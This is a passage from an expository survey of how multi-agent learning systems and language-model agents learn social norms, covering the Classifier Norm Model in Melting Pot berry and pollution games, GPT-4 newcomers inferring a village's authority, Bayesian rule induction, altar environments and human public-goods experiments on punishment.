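One problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on other material. If punishment works, gray agents become rare and scenes with them drop out of the record. In the formula a / (a + b), both a and b are then zero, so the loss no longer constrains the network's output for those scenes. The weights keep changing to fit other scenes, and the output for gray agents drifts. If it drifts below 0.5, agents lose their reward for punishing free riders, and free riding can return.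 The Otago programs had a similar problem when they deleted a norm because nobody had broken it recently.

The other is that stray shots could train the classifier to label cooperation as disapproved. The agents stop free riding quickly, so some may still be firing at random when most of the agents they hit are cooperating. Separate averaging probably makes this worse, because the classifier scores each scene relative to the average. While gray agents are common and receive many zaps, they keep that average high, and cooperators fall well below it. Once gray agents are gone, the average comes only from cooperators, and those that receive slightly more stray shots are classified as disapproved. The pseudoreward then gives every agent an incentive to fire at them.

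The researchers chose when to freeze the classifier by doing a trial run without freezing it and finding the point at which its balanced accuracy passed 90 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on zaps and its accuracy on non-zaps. Ordinary accuracy would be useless here because, if agents zap at 1 percent of opportunities, a classifier that always predicts no zap is right 99 percent of the time, though its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent. The appendix lists freezing after 100 million steps for the berry game and 50 million for the pollution game, although the main text gives 50 million when discussing the berry game.

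Freezing the classifiers conflicts with the purpose of the design. Vinitsky and colleagues wanted agents that could keep learning in the world without a separate training phase, and that could use a database of sanctions to adapt to the driving customs of a new city. But the agents use the database only to train their classifiers, so once the classifiers stop learning, new entries have no effect. If the group later began to punish something else, the classifiers would go on recommending punishment for the old offenses. Designers could instead mix old entries with new ones during training, a common remedy for forgetting. They would then have to decide how long to keep old entries, since an agent with a long memory would be slow to notice that its group had dropped a norm.

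## What the Classifier Norm Model achieved in two simulated commons

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the CNM in two games built with the Melting Pot suite. In both, agents earn reward by eating fruit, and more fruit grows if some of them do unrewarded work. Agents can do this work in more than one way, but those that choose different ways undo one another's efforts. A group therefore faces both the start-up problem and the free-rider problem. For comparison, the researchers trained groups of ordinary reinforcement learners, which had the same zapping beam but no pseudoreward for punishing in line with the group.

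### Planting berries of one color

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 sites where berries grow. (Allelopathic plants suppress the growth of their neighbors.) Each site is red, green or blue, and every episode starts with an equal mix. An agent can change a site's color by firing a planting beam at it. Eight agents prefer red berries and eight prefer green. An agent gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favorite color and 1 point for any other.

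At each step, an empty site produces a berry with probability 0.0000025 × c, where c is the number of sites of its color. Since there are c such sites, the color as a whole yields 0.0000025 × c² berries per step:

- **One color everywhere:** 0.0000025 × 384² = 0.37 berries per step
- **An even three-way split:** 3 × 0.0000025 × 128² = 0.12 berries per step

These yields are upper limits, because nothing new grows under an agent or where there is already a ripe berry, and a site produces nothing for ten steps after an agent eats from it. The version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a later release of the suite, has 348 sites and doubles the growth constant. That raises the yields to 0.61 and 0.20, but a single color still produces three times as much as an even split.

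If all the agents eat equally often and take the colors as they come, the two halves of the group earn the following:

| What the group plants | Points per step, agents that prefer red | Points per step, agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All red | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| All green | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| All blue | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Any single color is better for everyone than the even mix, but the two halves disagree about which one is best.

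Because the growth rule has squared terms, early moves toward a shared color add very few berries. Starting from an even mix, recoloring one site adds 0.000005 berries per step for the whole group. Once a color covers two-thirds of the sites, recoloring one more adds about 0.001, nearly 200 times as much. But by then an agent can leave the planting to others and spend its time eating.

The game comes from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020). That version had 24 agents, five colors and a steeper growth rule. Ordinary learners stalled when the most common color covered about 58 percent of the sites, even if all 24 agents had the same taste, because planting beyond that point no longer benefited the individual. Groups agreed on a color more thoroughly when the researchers disabled the zapping beam.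 The ability to punish therefore doesn't help by itself, and it can hinder agreement if agents use it mainly to fight over berries.

### Cleaning one of two pollutants

In Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow faster the more the amounts of two pollutants differ, and none grow when the amounts are equal. A group therefore has to choose one pollutant and clean only that, since an agent that cleans the other undoes its neighbors' work. Pollution returns to cleaned patches after a while, so the group has to keep cleaning.

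This description follows the paper's prose rather than the formula in its appendix, which must contain a misprint because it gives almost exactly the same growth whatever the agents clean.

Vinitsky and colleagues adapted the game from Clean Up, which has one kind of pollution and is hard for self-interested learners. In the benchmark tests of *Melting Pot 2.0*, only agents trained to maximize the group's average reward did significantly better than random in Clean Up. This training requires agents to share their rewards, which the CNM was designed to avoid.

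### More fruit, but no less zapping

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups in the berry game and 10 in the pollution game, each from a different random starting point.

The classifiers soon predicted zaps with high balanced accuracy. Because each prediction uses a single image, the researchers infer that the groups' early habits were simple. Agents may have zapped those of a particular color, or any agent that might compete for a berry in view, though the second habit would be a poor start for a norm about work.

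The classifiers' accuracy is partly self-fulfilling. When the pseudoreward was on, agents changed how they punished to match their classifiers, and accuracy quickly settled at a high level. It stayed fairly high after the researchers froze the classifiers, which suggests that the groups' punishment habits did not drift far from what the classifiers had learned.

In the berry game, CNM groups raised the average share of the most common color above 50 percent in the second half of the episode. They also earned a higher collective return, the total reward of all agents, than the ordinary learners. This total includes the penalties for being zapped but excludes the pseudoreward, so the CNM groups did not score higher simply because they received extra reward for punishing.

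A dominant share of 50 percent is far from full agreement. Compared with an even mix of the three colors, growth would be only 12 percent higher if the other two colors split the remaining sites equally, and 50 percent higher if one of them had all the rest. Planting a single color would triple growth. Groups also varied widely around the average. Some came close to planting a single color, while one fell back into complete free riding late in training.

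In the pollution game, CNM groups made the two pollutants more unequal than the ordinary learners did, and their collective return was higher.

The agents did not earn more by punishing less. They zapped about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game, and more often in the pollution game. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the gains must come from a change in how agents use zaps. This doesn't quite follow, because a second zap does far more damage than a first. In an evenly mixed field, the target loses only about 0.2 berries while frozen after a first zap, but the 10-point penalty for a second is roughly what an agent there earns in 1,000 steps. The same number of zaps would therefore do much less damage if agents spread them over more targets. Counting first and second zaps separately would show whether this happened. But the groups also planted more uniformly, so faster growth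 probably explains at least part of the gain.

### Two lessons for an agent that gets zapped

Since the pseudoreward is only for punishing, a CNM agent learns to plant the dominant color only if doing so noticeably reduces how often others zap it. To see whether this was so, Vinitsky and colleagues calculated the probability of being zapped for each color an agent might have. By Bayes' rule,

P(zapped | color) = P(color | zapped) × P(zapped) / P(color)

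Suppose that agents get zapped in 1 percent of steps overall, and that the zaps fall as follows:

| Agent's color | Share of all agents' time | Share of zaps | Chance of a zap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant color | 60% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Second most common color | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Gray | 20% | 50% | 2.5% |

The researchers compare these chances by subtracting their logarithms, and they call the differences "teaching signals". Teaching signal 1 compares gray, the usual color of a free rider, with the dominant color. Here it is log(2.5/0.5), or 1.6, so a free rider would get zapped only a fifth as often if it planted the dominant color. Teaching signal 2 compares the second most common color with the dominant one. Here it is log(1/0.5), or 0.7, so an agent that switched from the dominant color to the rival one would get zapped twice as often. The first signal discourages free riding,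 and the second discourages pulling the group toward a different color.

Vinitsky and colleagues report that the CNM strengthened the incentive to obey in both respects. But some of the first signal would exist without any norm, because a gray agent has just eaten and is probably standing among berries, where competitors have other reasons to zap it. Comparing CNM groups with ordinary learners helps separate the norm's effect from that of competition, since ordinary learners also fight over berries.

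### The bandwagon effect and the blue groups

The pseudoreward magnifies a small early bias in whom agents zap. This bandwagon effect pushes all the agents in the same direction before any of them has much to gain from planting. The direction depends on chance early on, and some groups settled on blue. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that if agents happen to plant blue early and punish free riders, the classifiers will learn to approve of planting blue. The group then stays with a color that no agent prefers. Agreeing on blue is still better than not agreeing, since everyone earns more than twice what they would from an even mix of colors. But compared with all blue, all red would double the income of the agents that prefer red without reducing anyone else's, and all green would do the same for the other half. Blue's one advantage is that both halves of the group earn the same.

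Random variation in whom the agents punish may not be the only cause of a group's final color. In the 2020 version of the game, Köster, McKee and colleagues made one berry color at a time brighter than the others, in groups with four equally large factions. The brighter color spread, so agents that learn from pixels can evidently settle on a color because it is easy to see. Vinitsky and colleagues do not report whether a group's early zapping predicts its final color. A direct test would be to add fake zaps against red agents to the record at the start of training and see whether fewer groups end up with red.

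A blue group would also have trouble leaving blue even if nobody punished anyone. Suppose the agents that prefer red gradually replant a blue field, and everyone still takes the colors as they come:

| Share of sites replanted red | Points per step, agents that prefer red | Points per step, agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One-third | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Two-thirds | 0.18 | 0.10 |
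| All | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The agents that prefer red earn less until red covers two-thirds of the field. The others lose income throughout the change and are no better off at the end, so they have no reason to help. Köster, McKee and colleagues proved that, in their version, no agent gains by being the only one to abandon a single-color field, unless it values another color far more highly. The growth rule therefore helps keep a group on blue, which makes it hard to tell how much of the stability is due to punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues saw some drift in groups with a lot of blue, possibly because no agent prefers blue.

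### Norms that do harm

In the CNM's worlds, an act is an offense only because the group punishes it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* treats human norms the same way. A choice is normative if there is a convention of encouraging it or discouraging the alternative, whether or not the choice does any good, so planting blue can be as much a norm as planting red.

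The blue groups are a mild case, because even a poorly chosen color is better than a mixture. If early accidents led a group to punish planting itself, the agents' own rewards would not reliably correct the mistake, since planting brings an individual little benefit. Such a group might look much like one with no norm, because hardly anyone would plant in either.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the CNM selects an outcome and keeps it stable, and that in some games it might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for social scientists who want to model real societies, which have many such norms. It is more troubling for the rival car companies they have in mind. Cars using the CNM could learn to honk at cautious drivers just because a few early honks were aimed at such drivers, and the cars' agreement would make the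 habit harder to break. The researchers also point out that maintaining any norm takes effort, which may not always be worthwhile.

### Removing parts of the design

To find out which features of the CNM matter, the researchers changed one at a time and trained ten groups for each change. They did this only in the pollution game, which has fewer agents and so runs faster.

| Change | Effect on collective return |
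|---|---|
| Classifier never frozen | Rises sharply early on, then quickly decays |
| Each agent learns only from sanctions it observes itself | Better than ordinary learners, but not as good as with public sanctions |
| Reward and penalty for punishing both set to 0.9 | Slightly lower than with the usual values, but still better than ordinary learners |

The researchers froze the classifiers in their main experiments because of the decay that occurred without freezing. The private-sanctions result shows that a group can gain something even without a public record. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that private learning does worse because it leaves each classifier with far fewer examples, which makes the norm noisier. If so, the disadvantage should be greater in larger groups, where an agent sees a smaller fraction of what goes on, but the experiment didn't test this. Companies reluctant to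 stream their cars' video to competitors would find it useful to know how much of the benefit they could get by sharing only some of the video.

Setting both values to 0.9 mainly lowers the penalty for punishing behavior the group approves of from its usual 2 in this game. An agent that zaps an innocent neighbor to get one extra apple then gains a net 0.1. The groups still did better than ordinary learners, so the design does not seem to need a penalty large enough to make such attacks unprofitable.

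None of these changes tests whether the classifiers have to learn from the group. The researchers could have tested this by rewarding agents for zapping a randomly chosen color that stayed fixed throughout training. If those groups did as well as the CNM groups, the benefit would come from having any shared target for punishment, and learning from others would matter only because it lets agents settle on a target without someone choosing it for them.

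### How much the games help

Both games give the CNM's classifiers the visible cues they need by sorting behavior into a few clear categories before learning begins. Unlike the marks in the poisoned-berry experiment, though, an agent's color does not show whether the agent has broken a rule.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to change when agents turn gray. When nearly every site has the same color, there is little left to plant, so even willing planters would turn gray as they ate and look like free riders. The researchers found that agents avoided this by rapidly recoloring berries. To remove this behavior, they had agents turn gray with probability 1 − m after eating a berry, where m is the dominant color's share of the sites. That probability is two in three with an even mix of colors and one in ten when one color covers 90 percent of the sites.

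In the pollution game, similarly, an agent keeps its color until it has eaten more than 20 apples in a row without cleaning.

The agents had learned to avoid looking like free riders, which after the recoloring was no longer the same as doing useful work. The designers could fix this by changing how the game displays behavior. The weakness could matter outside the game, because someone who puts a CNM agent on a real road cannot change how behavior looks there.

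The new rule also makes free riders harder to spot in a nearly uniform field. An agent that plants once and then eats ten berries still has its color 35 percent of the time if m is 0.9, compared with 0.1 percent if m is 0.5. But free riding does little harm by then, because little is left to plant.

The CNM also benefited from some tuning. Agents in a real setting would have no trial run from which to learn when to freeze their classifiers. The researchers also tried three pairs of values for the pseudoreward in the berry game and two in the pollution game. They took the underlying learning algorithm's settings from earlier papers, without tuning them for either the CNM or the ordinary learners. This modest tuning probably does not account for the whole difference, but the results show what the CNM can do with well-chosen settings.

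### Newcomers and later comparisons

The experiments did not test the situation that Vinitsky and colleagues use to motivate the design, in which a car arrives in a city with unfamiliar customs. The same agents played together in every episode, so none had to learn the norms of an established group. In a 2024 review that mentions the CNM, Sontuoso lists the ability to carry norms over to other populations and situations as an open question for this kind of research.

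*Melting Pot 2.0* includes test scenarios that resemble the newcomer's situation. In one, four agents that prefer red join twelve that habitually plant green, and have to go along with green to do well. A frozen classifier would seriously handicap these four. In another, two outsiders who plant red or green join fourteen residents, who should punish them to limit the damage if they go against the residents' convention. The first scenario would test compliance and the second enforcement, but the benchmark results published with the suite don't include the CNM.

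*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, a later study by other researchers, uses a related world with apples, a polluted river and marked territories. It places learners that doubt there are any norms among experienced agents that firmly believe in some. Those learners do not need sanctions, so the study does not test how the CNM learns.

An anonymous preprint, *Altared Environments*, returns to Allelopathic Harvest to ask what happens if designers choose the color. It contrasts its approach with the CNM but does not run the CNM itself. Sixteen agents with the same split in tastes played under three conditions, and in each of them a zapped agent lost 10 points:

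| Condition | What the agent that zaps receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | Nothing | No color takes over |
| Hidden rule | +10 for hitting an agent that is not red, −10 for hitting a red one | Over 95 percent one color |
| Altar | The same, and a patch in the center of the map displays red berries | Over 95 percent one color, with fewer free riders |

The groups with the altar earned the most throughout training, not counting what agents gained or lost by zapping others. They also zapped offenders more often as training went on, while agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing.

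These groups came much closer to a single color than the average CNM group, but their incentives were also much stronger. They received 10 points for a correct punishment, compared with the CNM's 0.2, and every zap took 10 points from the target, not just a second one in quick succession. The preprint's evidence of agreement on a color also comes from snapshots of trained groups, while Vinitsky and colleagues averaged over 20. The comparison does show a tradeoff in having a designer set the rule. A group rewarded for enforcing red has no incentive to drift to blue, but the designer has to overrule the half of its agents that would have preferred green.

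## Learning which authority a group follows, 2024

A newcomer usually joins a group after its members have settled what they punish, and may see only a few punishments before breaking a norm. The CNM fits this situation poorly because its agents form their norms together during training and depend on seeing many public sanctions. In 2024, Sarkar and colleagues placed one language-model agent in a simulated village whose other members already agreed on what to criticize, and tested whether it could work out which authority the villagers followed.

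A newcomer who knows which authority a group follows can learn its norms with much less observation. For example, a sailor who notices that the people of a port obey the harbormaster and ignore the mayor can then ask the harbormaster about the rules, including those for acts the sailor has never seen anyone punish. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the harbormaster is the port's classification institution.

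### Choosing what to punish

Sarkar and colleagues treat punishment as a second game that people play on top of the first. In this sanction game, a player's move is a rule that sorts acts into those the player will punish and those the player will let pass. If u is what someone earns in the original game and v is what other people's punishments take away, that person ends up with

u′ = u − v

A cooperation dilemma exists if one player would gain by deviating while everyone else does what is best for the group. Sanctions resolve it if they exceed the deviator's gain, as the penalty of 3 did in the irrigation example.

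Many sorting rules would work equally well. For example, the farmers could punish anyone who fails to dig in the east, or anyone who fails to dig in the west. Game theorists have shown more generally, in the folk theorem, that threats of punishment can sustain any cooperative outcome if a game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough. The players still have to settle on one of these outcomes.

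Sarkar and colleagues argue that classification institutions solve this problem by creating what the game theorist Robert Aumann called a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light does the same. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing together. A driver who crosses alone gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both cross they crash and lose 10 each. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other. If the other driver obeys the light, the payoffs are:

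| Signal | Obey | Disobey |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | −10 |

Obeying a traffic light is a correlated equilibrium because neither driver can gain by disobeying as long as the other obeys. The light cannot physically stop a car, and if other drivers ignored it, a sensible driver would too.

A chieftain who tells a village to pick apples can coordinate criticism in the same way. As long as the others criticize by the chieftain's rule, a villager gains nothing by using a private rule instead. (The paper's inequality for this condition works only if v is a gain, although v is a cost in the formula above.) The chieftain's authority depends entirely on what the villagers do, so a newcomer cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the chieftain has it.

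### Two questions and a set of weights

The newcomer in the experiments is a generative agent: GPT-4, a language model, reads descriptions of what is happening and chooses what to do. Sarkar and colleagues added a "normative module" to the agent. Whenever GPT-4 proposes an action, such as picking plums, the module prompts it to judge whether the community would criticize that action and whether each chieftain would. If a chieftain's verdicts keep matching the community's, the community is probably following that chieftain.

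The agent tracks how well each chieftain matches the community using the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Every chieftain starts with the same weight and loses part of it whenever their verdict differs from the community's. To predict whether an act will draw criticism, the algorithm adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

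Sarkar and colleagues do not specify how much weight a mistake costs. For illustration, suppose it costs half. Ophilia, a chieftain in their village, calls for apples, and an invented rival calls for plums:

| Round | The newcomer picks | Neighbors' reaction | Ophilia's weight | Rival's weight | Ophilia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Plums | Criticism | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
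| 2 | Apples | None | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3 | Apples | Criticism | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |

In round 1, the rival's rule wrongly implies that picking plums is fine, so the rival loses half its weight. In round 2, the rule implies that the neighbors will object to apples, and they don't, so the rival's weight halves again. The criticism in round 3 halves Ophilia's weight, though it might come from a neighbor in a bad mood. She still has twice as much weight as her rival, so the newcomer goes on picking apples.

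The same arithmetic limits how often a newcomer can be wrong. Whenever the weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. With N chieftains, M wrong votes leave a total of at most N × (3/4)^M. If the true authority has been wrong m times, its own weight is (1/2)^m, which cannot be more than the total. Solving for M gives

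M ≤ 2.4 × (m + log₂ N)

If the villagers always follow their chieftain, m is 0, and the vote can be wrong at most twice with two chieftains and nine times with sixteen. A few sanctions are enough because the newcomer is only choosing from a short list. But the agent learns its weights from GPT-4's answers about the community, so the guarantee means little if GPT-4 misjudges what the neighbors think.

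### A village with one chieftain or several

The simulated village, Skymeadow, has up to five crops: apples, bananas, peaches, oranges and plums. At the start of each timestep, the chieftains announce which crop to pick. The villagers then talk, and everyone harvests a crop. Sanctions are spoken criticisms. The researchers instructed the newcomer to "be a good citizen" and told the agents that the village does better if everyone picks the same crop. They measured what the newcomer picked once its behavior had settled, which took four to eight timesteps, and compared this with what an agent without a normative module picked.

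In one experiment, the only chieftain, Ophilia, called for apples, but the other villagers all picked some other fruit and criticized anyone who obeyed her. With only one neighbor, the agent with the module still often picked apples, especially when it had more kinds of fruit to choose from. With five neighbors, it almost stopped picking them. The agent without the module kept picking many apples despite its neighbors' criticism.

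Sarkar and colleagues consider the mistake with one neighbor reasonable, since the community then consists of the newcomer, the chieftain and one other person. A shortage of criticism probably doesn't explain it. If each disagreement halved Ophilia's weight, one persistent critic would reduce it to 1/256 in eight timesteps. GPT-4 may have been reluctant to treat one villager's opinion as the community's. Adding neighbors gave the agent more people to copy as well as more critics, so the experiment cannot show that the number of critics made the difference.

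The villagers' stated reasons would not have helped the newcomer much. In a published transcript, they appeal to "the elders' wisdom" and urge one another to diversify the harvest, but nearly all of them then pick bananas.

In the other experiment, several chieftains made announcements, and all the neighbors followed the same chieftain in what they picked and criticized. The agent with the module picked the approved fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every setting. The agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when it had few neighbors.

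### What the village experiments leave open

These results are encouraging, but they do not establish that the agent had identified an authority. In both experiments, a newcomer that ignored the chieftains and copied its neighbors would have scored perfectly. If the chieftain switched from apples to plums, an agent that knew whom the village followed would pick plums right away, while an imitator would first need to see what others had picked. Being able to follow a new rule immediately is the main reason to look for an authority.

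The comparison also does not show which part of the module helped. Asking GPT-4 whether the community would criticize an act may be enough to draw its attention to the criticism, even without the weights. Sarkar and colleagues did not test the questions separately.

The neighbors followed fixed scripts, so they never changed their minds, made exceptions or took sides. Each setting had only three trials. GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026, so both the failures and the size of the module's advantage may be out of date. The researchers say that the module improves the group's welfare, but they did not model payoffs and measured only whether the newcomer picked the right fruit. The experiments therefore test compliance but not whether the newcomer criticized the right people, although enforcement is part of what the researchers mean by normative competence.

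Sarkar and colleagues also count incentives as part of that competence, so an agent must be both able and motivated to punish and to respond to punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had applied the phrase to machines three months earlier, in February 2024, when they wrote of "normatively-competent autonomous systems".

### Inferring rules from what people avoid

Many groups have no chieftain. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell discuss such groups in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a classification institution implicit if outsiders can learn its verdicts only by observing what people do, avoid and punish.

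Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built learners for groups of this kind. Their agents pick apples, clean a river and move among marked territories. A learner assumes that everyone else is pursuing their own reward while obeying the same rules, so when someone passes up an easy gain, a shared rule may be the reason.

To turn this idea into numbers, the learner estimates how much each available action is worth to the other agent, with and without a given rule. It then assumes that the agent chooses an action worth Q with probability proportional to e^Q. Suppose picking an apple in a neighbor's territory is worth 2 and walking past it is worth 1. Without a rule, an agent would walk past with probability

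e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27

If a rule against picking it lowers the value of picking by 3, to −1, the probability of walking past rises to 0.88. Each time an agent walks past such an apple, the odds that the rule exists therefore rise by a factor of 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3. A learner that starts out 5 percent sure of the rule would be more than 95 percent sure after five such observations, without seeing any sanctions.

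In the main test, one learner joined three experienced agents for 300 steps. It considered 68 possible rules, of which the others followed five. Some were prohibitions, such as not picking apples in foreign territory. Others were obligations, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river when it was more than 30 percent dirty. The learner's recall was the share of the real rules that it came to accept, and its precision was the share of accepted rules that were real:

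| Steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had typically accepted about four of the five real rules and roughly nine others. Some of the others were near duplicates, because the learner judged each rule separately. Agents that clean the river whenever it is at least 30 percent dirty also clean it when it is 40 percent dirty, so a rule with either threshold fits their behavior.

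The learner also mistook circumstances for rules. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and concluded that moving then was forbidden. Someone who avoids everything others happen to avoid will rarely offend anyone, but may give up a lot for no reason. Seeing a few sanctions, or a few harmless violations go unpunished, could correct such mistakes.

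The learner also missed a real rule because the others found it hard to follow. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but had to run after the cleaner to do it. After 300 steps, the learner was only 40 percent confident that this duty existed.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that agents trained by trial and error need millions of steps to learn norms. The comparison favors their method because their learner starts with a working model of its world, a full view of what everyone does, and a list of candidate rules that includes all the real ones, while the CNM's agents start with none of these.

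Rules learned by watching others comply last only as long as novices see enough compliance. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced each of six agents with a novice when its life ended. A prohibition against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only two of the six agents, so novices saw little of it. Agents that were unsure of a duty also sometimes gave up halfway through performing it, which made it even harder for others to notice.

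### A rule on display

An altar displays the rule, so newcomers don't have to work it out. In *Altared Environments*, by Trivedi, Hadfield and colleagues, a patch of red berries displayed the rule.

An agent has to visit the altar to learn from it. Each agent has a memory slot, which is empty until the agent steps onto the altar and then holds the color displayed there. At first, the agents don't know that the display is related to punishment. Trivedi, Hadfield and colleagues expected them to learn the connection from their rewards, then to punish anyone who had not planted the displayed color, and finally to plant it themselves. After 400 rounds of training, most agents in the altar groups had stopped planting other colors and free riding, which was not true of the groups without an altar.

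However, the altar showed red throughout, so an agent could learn from its rewards alone to punish anyone who wasn't red, without ever using the display. Groups with an altar earned more than groups with the same rewards but no altar, so the altar evidently had some effect, but the experiment does not show that agents had learned to read it. Showing that would require a display that changes from one episode to the next. *Altared Environments* leaves changing and conflicting altars to future work, as well as testing its prediction that agents familiar with altars would adapt quickly to a new group.

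### Announcements, compliance and sanctions

The methods differ most in what a newcomer has to see and what it must have beforehand:

| Method | What the agent observes | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| CNM | Many public sanctions, and occasions when nobody punished | Knowledge of which acts are sanctions |
| Normative module | Announcements, and enough criticism to tell which ones the group enforces | A language model that can judge what would draw criticism |
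| Bayesian rule induction | What other agents do and avoid | A list of possible rules and a model of the world |
| Altar | The displayed rule, and its own rewards for punishing | An environment that rewards correct punishment |

An announcement conveys the most information for the least effort. A sign that forbids ball games covers all of them, including those nobody has tried yet. But if children play ball under the sign every afternoon while their parents watch, the sign doesn't show what people will punish. Compliance is usually easy to observe, but a newcomer can't tell from it whether a behavior is a rule, a habit or an accident. Newcomers can use sanctions to tell these apart and to learn which announcements to take seriously, so sanctions are worth watching for even when there is an altar or a chieftain to consult.

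Li and colleagues found in 2026 that language-model agents learn hardly anything from watching others comply.

### Later definitions and proposals

Researchers have since used these ideas mainly in definitions and proposals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formal framework as a way for agents to learn norms quickly. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute defines normative competence mathematically. An agent is competent to within ε if, across the groups it might join, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew each group's rules from the start.

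Perfect competence may be impossible by this standard. Suppose a village forbids either apples or plums, with equal probability, and a newcomer has to pick one to find out which is forbidden. If the penalty for breaking the rule is 3, even the best newcomer loses 1.5 on average, so ε cannot be less than 1.5. The newcomer could avoid this loss if the rule were stated in an announcement they already knew to be authoritative.

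The essay distinguishes competence from compliance. It measures compliance by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the group's established behavior, whether or not anyone punishes those acts. An agent that litters only when nobody is looking could be highly competent but not compliant. This distinction matters for all the methods that learn from sanctions, because an agent that learns only to avoid punishment has no reason to obey a rule that nobody is enforcing.

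Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also propose classification institutions for software agents. For example, a panel of citizens could maintain a written standard, and an agent unsure about an act could consult an online service that applied the standard. The service would be somewhat like an altar whose contents the community could change. People and other agents would still have to punish according to its verdicts, and a newcomer would still have to find out whether they did.

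*Reading the Room*, a more direct successor to normative modules, tests several new designs in communities where no chieftain announces the rule.

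## Sanctions as messages to those who watch

A CNM agent learns what to punish from sanctions on others, but it learns what to avoid only when others zap it. People often learn both by watching. One explanation is that people who see someone else penalized avoid the act to escape the same penalty. The other is that a sanction is also a message, from which anyone who sees or hears of it can learn what the group disapproves of.

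Punishing offenders to deter onlookers is an old idea. *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* (2020) calls it "general prevention" and distinguishes it from both deterring the offender and retribution. Suppose a visitor to a park sees a warden fine someone for walking on the grass. If she learns only that walking on the grass can lead to a fine, we should expect her to keep off it only when a warden is nearby. If she also learns that people disapprove, she may keep off it even when she is alone, and frown at others who walk on it.

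| What an observer sees or hears | If a sanction is only a cost | If a sanction is also a message |
|---|---|---|
| Wardens fine people on the grass, but never work on Sundays | She crosses the grass on Sundays | She tends to keep off it on Sundays too |
| A friend criticizes the prime minister, who will never hear of it | Nothing changes | She revises her idea of how a prime minister should behave |
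| A spiteful warden fines someone | She avoids the same act near that warden | She learns little about what the group forbids |

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a remark that cannot punish its target, the prime minister. Most everyday sanctions both penalize someone and express disapproval, so researchers need experiments to separate the two.

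### Punishment with and without a stated norm

Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, tested punishment and messages separately and together in a game with 144 students in Valencia. The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every member had 20 tokens, chose how many to put into a common pool, and then saw what the others had put in. In rounds 11 to 20 only, members of twelve groups could punish someone in their group by paying 1 token to take 3 from them. Another twelve groups could send free messages saying "One should contribute X", with one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was the right thing to do, or there would be consequences otherwise. The remaining twelve could do both.

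| What groups could do in rounds 11 to 20 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Send messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups that could do both contributed the most and punished far less than groups that could only punish. Their members assigned 0.16 punishment points on average, compared with 1.24 in the punishment-only groups. They were the only groups that earned clearly more in rounds 11 to 20 than in rounds 1 to 10.

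The middle column probably overstates the advantage of having both options over punishment alone, because the groups that could only punish started lower. Between the first ten rounds and rounds 16 to 20, contributions rose by 6.2 tokens with both options, 4.4 with punishment and 1.6 with messages. The last column is better evidence that messages had a lasting effect. The groups that had used both options still gave slightly more than at the start, while the other groups gave less. Fear of punishment cannot explain this, because nobody could punish from round 21. However, contributions in the groups that had used both options fell by more than a third, and members may have kept giving only because others in their group did.

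Besides expressing disapproval, the messages included a number, so members could agree on how much to give. Groups that could only punish had to find a level by trial and error. One of the three reasons was a threat, which members could carry out only if they could also punish. Andrighetto and colleagues note a different result from Marco Janssen and colleagues, who let participants communicate more freely and found that cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment.

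The experiment suggests that punishment works better when people know what it is for. It does not test what onlookers learn, because each student saw only the points and messages they received.

Andrighetto and colleagues also simulated the game with agents that had two equally weighted drives. An "individual drive" made an agent repeat actions that had brought good payoffs. A "normative drive" grew stronger as the agent saw others obey the norm, mention it or punish others for breaking it. The normative drive stayed weak with punishment alone because nobody stated the norm. With messages alone, cooperation began high but fell as violations went unpunished. The simulated groups behaved much like the students, although their cooperation fell faster after round 20. Two such drives are enough to produce the pattern, but the researchers built in the normative drive, so the match does not show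 that people have one.

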